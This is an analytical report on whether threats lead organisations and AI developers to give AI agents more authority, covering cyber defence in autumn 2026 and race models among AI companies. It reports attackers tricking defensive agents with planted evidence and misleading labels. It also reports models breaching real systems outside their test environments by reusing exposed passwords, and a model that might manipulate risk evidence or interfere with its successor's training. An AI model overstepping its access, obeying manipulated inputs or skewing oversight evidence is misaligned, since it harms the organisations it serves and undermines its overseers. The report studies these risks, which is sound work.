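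The comparison also fails on attribution. Ballistic missiles, they write, "have a return address", but investigators can often trace a hacker only as far as another victim's abandoned computer. In 2008 the US military found malicious code on Central Command networks, including classified ones. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not establish which. The code had arrived on a flash drive, so the Pentagon banned flash drives throughout its forces. The Pentagon could take this defensive step without knowing who was responsible, but it could not have retaliated safely.

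The other difference is that cyberattacks do less harm, and victims can often repair it. Feaver and Geers count this against pre-delegation, because a smaller danger gives leaders less reason to run the risk. But a mistaken response may also do less harm, and in the earlier illustration the case for delegating depended on the ratio between the two harms. Wrongly isolating an office computer does far less harm than letting an intruder spread, so the ratio favours delegation. Feaver and Geers describe responses ranging from discarding hostile traffic, through stopping one process on the attacking computer, to shutting that computer down or even bombing it. For a counterattack, the ratio may not favour delegation, because the attacker might be using a hijacked hospital server.

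They concluded that commanders would probably receive advance authority for defence rather than attack, and might not need it even for defence, since network administrators could already block malicious code. They also argued that most intrusions moved at human speed, through many steps at which a defender could notice them. AI has weakened that argument. The FBI reports that agents rapidly combine several minor configuration errors to take control of a system.

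### American rules on striking back

Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in 2012, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. But a department head could act against an imminent threat or a continuing attack if there was no time to obtain that approval. The directive pre-delegated authority in case time ran short, much as Eisenhower's rules for air defence had.

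In 2018 Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allowed the president to give the defence secretary standing authority for some operations. That year Congress also authorised military action in foreign networks against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them was running a sustained campaign of cyberattacks on the United States.

The change partly fits the hypothesis, because foreign hacking had made the country feel more exposed and officials complained that approval took too long. But the administration also wanted to go on the offensive more often, which was a change of doctrine. The new rules went beyond the defensive authority that Feaver and Geers had thought most likely, although both had warned that cyber authority could spread to offence more easily than nuclear authority could, because cyber weapons do less damage. In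 both years, the authority went to officials rather than to software.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late September 2026, Martin reported that software companies were issuing a record number of security fixes, but nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks. On 3 November, NCSC head Richard Horne warned that Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts still had not observed more exploitation (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

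Many of the attackers used ARTEX, one of several programs in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers designed these programs to help organisations test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), by the US federal cybersecurity agency CISA, reported "numerous incidents" at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

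The size of the rise is unclear. A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Part of the rise may come from better recognition of attacks, because ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the requests it sends. Officials blamed technical problems for most of a series of outages at Microsoft and federal agencies that autumn (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so a defensive agent that treated each outage as an attack would usually have been wrong. Still, British and American agencies independently described the same tools and the same trend, so a real increase is likely.

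They also agreed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the new tools were easy to detect, at least for now. A defender can therefore reduce its vulnerability, as governments did when they put missiles on submarines, instead of delegating authority to AI agents.

But good practice now requires speed too. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. A small organisation can't test that many fixes by hand. If it installs them automatically, it delegates an action that is harder than most to undo. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows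 computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

### Did defenders let agents do more?

American advice moved in the direction the hypothesis predicts. On 3 December, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA had issued new defensive guidance, and two days later the FBI called for automatic containment. But the FBI did not recommend automating everything. It wanted organisations to investigate suspicious internet addresses before blocking them, because cloud companies reassign addresses and a block might hit an innocent user. It also wanted a person to approve any payment, or any change to records or system settings, by a tool that reads outside material.

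Britain's record fits the hypothesis less easily, because the NCSC announced its Cyber Shield project in July, before it had seen the rise in attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a planned network of agents that would find and deal with weaknesses "beyond human scale", with each organisation controlling its own agents. Computer Weekly adds that the agents might do so without human intervention. A plan made in fear of future attacks still supports the hypothesis, though.

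Yet two months later Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, wrote in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders could not use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's program can detect whether a break-in has worked, but a defender's program often can't detect whether it has made the network safer, and it experiments on systems people are using. Martin quotes Chismon's examples of a fix that disables remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of a business from working. Chismon concluded that defenders could not yet rely on defensive agents. When the attacks increased, the agency's main advice was still to get the basics right.

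Joint guidance from Britain and its partners is equally cautious. It advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to an NCSC post in New Business. In *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, Greenberg quotes the guidance's rule that an agent is not ready if its owner cannot "understand, monitor or contain" what it does.

All of this is advice and doesn't show what organisations did. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, found that 87 per cent were seeing more AI-driven threats and that few felt ready for them. Darktrace sells AI defences, so it benefits from that fear. It also published the results in April, months before the autumn attacks. These findings don't show that organisations gave agents more authority because they felt threatened.

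No public survey seems to show whether defenders widened their agents' authority after September, or whether the more exposed ones widened it further. Researchers could test this by asking organisations which of the five actions their software could take without approval in August and in December, then comparing those that had been attacked with similar ones that had not. They would need to account for size, because large companies attract more attacks and can also afford better software. The evidence from autumn 2026 so far shows that a rising threat changed some official advice, but not that it changed defenders' behaviour.

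### Turning a defence against its owner

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, warns that attackers may trick automated defenders into causing damage. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he finds no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence, but lists the defender's need for reliability among the attacker's advantages.

Attackers can already turn simple automatic defences against the people they protect. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock the user out. An attacker has more ways to manipulate an agent that reads and interprets text. The FBI reports that attackers label their traffic with reassuring words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". An agent that accepted these labels might let the attacker through. An attacker might also get an agent to disconnect healthy machines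 by planting signs of infection on them.

The FBI recommends automatic containment, but it also recommends human approval before a tool that reads untrusted material changes system settings. These recommendations are hard to combine for a defensive agent, because it reads logs that contain text written by attackers, and revoking an account changes a setting. An organisation could avoid the conflict by using fixed rules for containment and letting the AI only advise, but fixed rules are easier for an attacker to learn.

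An attacker could exploit an agent that isolates machines on weak evidence. Suppose that wrongly isolating a machine costs a company $1,000, while waiting for approval during a real intrusion costs $100,000. If isolation always stops the intruder, the company should isolate a machine whenever the chance of a real intrusion exceeds about 1 per cent. For a hospital machine that would cost $100,000 to isolate wrongly, the threshold is 50 per cent. An attacker who knows about the 1 per cent threshold can plant weak signs of infection on 500 ordinary machines, and the agent will do $500,000 of damage by disconnecting them all.

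The company could let the agent isolate at most 20 machines an hour without a person's approval. That would limit the damage from a trick to $20,000 in the first hour, but if a real intruder reached 500 machines in that hour, the agent would leave 480 of them connected. A shared defence such as Cyber Shield would face the same choice on a national scale, because agents could pass a false alarm between organisations and disconnect many of them at once.

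Agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker's help. Martin recounts that during security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Cyber Shield's plans include "red" agents that look for weaknesses, and the FBI recommends automated testing of networks. Both would mean running similar agents on systems people depend on.

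Slow approval can also harm people. While a manager decides whether to disconnect a server, the intruder may be copying patients' records or locking a council's files. The people harmed by the delay are less visible to the person deciding. Chismon remarked that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that took down the same systems, except that "the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". A security chief who expects blame for a mistaken shutdown, but sympathy after a break-in, has a reason to keep requiring human approval even when automatic isolation would do less harm. Fear of blame could therefore hold back delegation in the organisations that attackers threaten most.

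## Competition between AI developers: does fear of falling behind widen what AI systems may do?

The companies that build AI agents also use them in their own work. Anthropic's Claude models had written over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's internal repositories as of May 2026, according to a Fudan University summary of a company document. Before early 2025 the share was in single digits. The threat to an AI company is being overtaken by a rival rather than disarmed by an enemy. If the hypothesis holds here, companies that fear being overtaken would be expected to let their models do more without asking anyone.

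### Doing the work and approving it

Inside an AI company, a model can write code and merge it into the shared codebase, run experiments, evaluate other models, and help decide whether a new model is ready for release. A model that drafts a change for an engineer to read and accept does the work but has no authority over the result. Delegation begins when the model can merge the change, start the experiment or release the product without a further order. The 80 per cent figure measures only who wrote the code, and according to the Fudan summary, the code still goes through review.

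But heavy use can weaken that review. According to the same summary, engineers now merge about eight times as much code each quarter as they did in 2024. If the staff had stayed the same size, someone who used to spend an hour a day reading other people's changes would now need eight. Anthropic has grown, so the increase per person is smaller, but hurried reviewers could still lose real authority to the model, as hurried bosses do in Aghion and Tirole's theory.

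The volume of code is a poor guide to how much research the models have taken over. If every project needs equal hours of coding and other work, and neither can replace the other, then eliminating coding time would let the same researchers finish only twice as many projects and merge only twice as much code. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers now write code where they once did something else, or write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa discusses a similar limit, and notes that others at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, disagree with the modelling.

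Judging other models is a more sensitive job, because the verdict may determine whether people look more closely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a plan to log all the company's critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. A named officer approves decisions about development and release, but the policy anticipates that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The officer would then still make the decisions, but would rely on a model's account of the facts. The policy describes how a model that staff rely on heavily might interfere with the training of its successor.

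### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model works like this:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and an upper limit *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill largely decides the race. When it is low, cutting corners does.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
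- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, and the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s*, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

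s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more hostility both reduce caution.

If each team knows its own capability *c* but not the others', it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk, because the extra danger matters to them only if they win, which is unlikely. The most capable team still wins, so a disaster requires every team to be fairly weak.

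When every team's capability is known, the danger shifts to the leading teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which makes winning worth about *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of the prize's value that the second team loses if the leader wins instead. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. Any higher level of safety gives the second team reason to overtake, so the leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks.

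The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which capability runs from 0 to 4.

| Teams | Hostility | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In these examples, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always safest, but that public knowledge could be safer than private knowledge when hostility and *µ* were both low. Using a later model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that learning about rivals' capabilities could either raise or lower the risk, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

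Applying the model to delegation assumes that human approval both slows the work and catches serious mistakes, because otherwise removing it would not count as lower safety in the model. If reviewers merely sign what the AI systems produce, a company can drop them without becoming much less safe.

### When the team behind gambles

Armstrong and colleagues modelled the outcome of the race directly. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models the race over time between two states whose knowledge grows at an uncertain pace. In each period a state can wait or deploy the technology, and a more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that is behind holds back if hostility is moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. If hostility is high and the state is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on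 safety, and catching up would then lower the risk to both states.

An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the laggard's loss is 1 in a disaster and *e* in a defeat. If it waits, it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of defeat, so its expected loss is 0.8*e*. If it cuts corners, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 30 per cent chance of defeat, so its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.3*e*. Cutting corners is better if *e* is above 0.4. For a weaker laggard with only a 30 per cent chance of winning by cutting corners, and the same chance of disaster, *e* would have to be above about 0.67.

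The two models make different predictions about a close race. When capabilities are public, Armstrong and colleagues expect a leader with a rival close behind to be the most reckless. Stafford and colleagues expect that, if hostility is high, the greater danger comes from a capable team that is still behind.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that making a risky technology safer can tempt competitors to use it when they would otherwise have held back. Better monitoring could have a similar effect, since a company that gets better at spotting misbehaviour by its agents may let them do more and lose some of the protection it gained.

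*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people competed in a race of at least five rounds. A "Safe" choice moved a player forward one step and an "Unsafe" choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

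The paper's title overstates its results. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more cautious and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The effect of falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players. It was barely statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and it applied when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Winners also chose Unsafe more often on average than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe moves are faster. The most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. Players tended to answer an Unsafe move with another, which is evidence that rivals imitate each other regardless of who is ahead.

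### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a policy that separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it could not promise to take those industry-wide measures alone.

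Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone resembles the hypothesis that fear of falling behind widens what AI systems may do. If one developer paused while others carried on, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor cites an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

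Other reasons had little to do with rivals. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need might also be impossible for one company to build. The post cites a RAND report that called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible", so even a company with no competitors would have had trouble keeping that promise.

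In an appendix to the February policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. This is close to the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, so these terms describe its position in February.

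None of this gave an AI system any new authority. The company removed a condition under which it would have had to stop, and in the same policy it promised to monitor its models more closely. The change is better evidence that competition weakens safety commitments than that it leads companies to delegate.

### A faster laboratory and a slower one

By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing enough of Anthropic's research to change the company's pace. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal data estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The evaluators tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the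 current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

These figures measure what AI contributes, and a company could get the same benefit with a person approving every step. But they also show how much progress a company might lose while waiting for approval. If its research runs at twice its former speed, a week of waiting holds up as much progress as it used to make in two weeks.

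Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could speed up other developers. In the 2013 race model, such secrecy often makes a race safer, but here it also keeps outsiders from checking how much authority Anthropic's AI systems have.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, but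 agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

If fear of rivals ruled the companies' decisions, faster progress should have made them less willing to wait. Several instead slowed down or asked for help in doing so:

- In June 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic asked developers to build a way to slow or stop together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage.
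- In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help create a mechanism for slowing development. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours and later paused some training.
- In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because it fell short in safety tests. OpenAI released a successor in November.
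- In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Fear of unwanted use explains these decisions better than fear of rivals. Fortune writes that a wave of incidents with rogue AI agents prompted the employees' letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the sudden speed of progress since the summer as one reason for slowing down. He also warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". The employees' letter asked for a common mechanism because a company that stops alone may lose ground, which suggests that the signatories felt competitive pressure even as they tried to resist it.

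OpenAI's decision counts against the hypothesis. Days earlier, Karpf (2026) had written in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was beating OpenAI at its own game. A company in that position had a strong motive to release its new model, yet people at OpenAI kept control of the decision and held the model back. However, the delay was short, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason for it, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

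Amodei's November proposals deal directly with delegation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace overall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

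The difference between the two waits gives a rough idea of the effect of competition. Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to accept it too. That supports the hypothesis, since the company lets its models work on their successors sooner than it thinks everyone should. But even the shorter wait restricts the models' authority, which the company was free to leave unrestricted. Investors may not have minded much either, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent that morning.

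### Governments that say they have no choice

Governments can make the same argument about one another. If a hostile country will build powerful AI whatever happens, holding back one's own companies seems reckless. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The argument affects delegation indirectly, by making governments reluctant to require human approval or outside tests.

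*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the argument as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country then gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

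The paper objects that racing may bring less than its advocates expect and that it makes the rival more likely to race. The second objection undermines the calculation. If holding back lowers the chance that the rival races from 90 to 40 per cent, a country can expect 1.8 points from holding back and only 1.3 from racing. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the rival is responding to what it sees the other country do or would race regardless.

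Developers may find it hard to tell from the inside whether fear of falling behind is leading them to let AI systems do more. Fear of a rival can also persist after the rival is gone. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb in July. But governments do not always act as though they have no choice. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although his plan would also keep American controls on exports to China.

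### Strength or fear

Public evidence seems to count against the idea that weakness leads to delegation, which implies that the companies furthest behind should delegate most. The evidence of heavy reliance on AI is clearest for Anthropic, which Karpf describes as "currently winning" the race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock market flotation on the way.

Capability and profit explain this without fear of falling behind. The company with the best model has the most useful agent, so it gains the most from using it, and even a monopolist would want cheap code. Heavy use of the agent may also have helped produce the company's lead. In terms of the earlier cost comparison, a better model raises the benefit of delegating and may also seem to lower the risk.

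The evidence comes mostly from one company that gave outside evaluators access and published figures about itself. A struggling competitor might let its agents merge code without review and not disclose it. Usage figures also don't establish that the leading company has removed more human checks than the others.

Developers in the lead may also feel insecure. In February, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Amodei writes of a "real tension" in leading the field, because a leader can more easily pull others towards good practice but also speeds everyone up. In the 2013 model, too, a developer with a small lead has good reason to be afraid.

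This reply saves the hypothesis but makes it untestable. If laggards delegate because they are behind and leaders because someone might catch them, no company's behaviour could count against it. Comparing the same company at different times would make it testable again. A leader driven by fear should restrict its agents when its lead grows and loosen the restrictions after a rival releases a better model. Anthropic became more cautious in the autumn of 2026, when Karpf judged it to be ahead, which fits this prediction. But the rogue agents and the faster research arrived over the same months, and they would have given a laggard reason for caution as well.

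### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike a government after a decapitation strike, a company that loses its lead still has its staff, its computers and most of its customers. It can raise money, hire its rival's researchers or build a cheaper product. Its chief executive can still be reached, so it doesn't need an agent that acts only when its leaders can't be. Delegating authority over nuclear weapons can deter an attack, but a company that gives its agents more authority is more likely to alarm its rivals into doing the same.

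The comparison is closer if a lead can become permanent. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and AI then doubles the leader's pace but not its rival's. Over the next year the leader makes two years' progress at the old pace while the rival makes one, so the gap grows from six months to eighteen. If this continued, the rival might never catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. An executive who believes that has more reason to fear falling behind than one who expects an ordinary contest over market share. But it is unclear how far the acceleration METR measured extends to messier work.

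Authority over nuclear weapons changed through distinct decisions, such as Eisenhower's approval of written instructions or the installation of coded locks, while an AI agent's authority usually grows through small permissions. A company might let a model suggest code changes, then merge minor fixes that an engineer checks later, then merge anything that passes the automatic tests. It might later let the model start experiments within a budget, and eventually full training runs. Each step can look reasonable because the last one went well, and managers can reverse any of them within minutes.

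Reversing all of these permissions would be harder, because engineers who have not read most of the code would first have to learn how it works. The gradual pace also makes it hard to tell when a company delegated authority or what it feared at the time. Anthropic's 14-day wait is unusual because outsiders could check it. For most other permissions, they would need to know how many changes a company merges that no person has read, and whether that number jumps after a competitor's launch.
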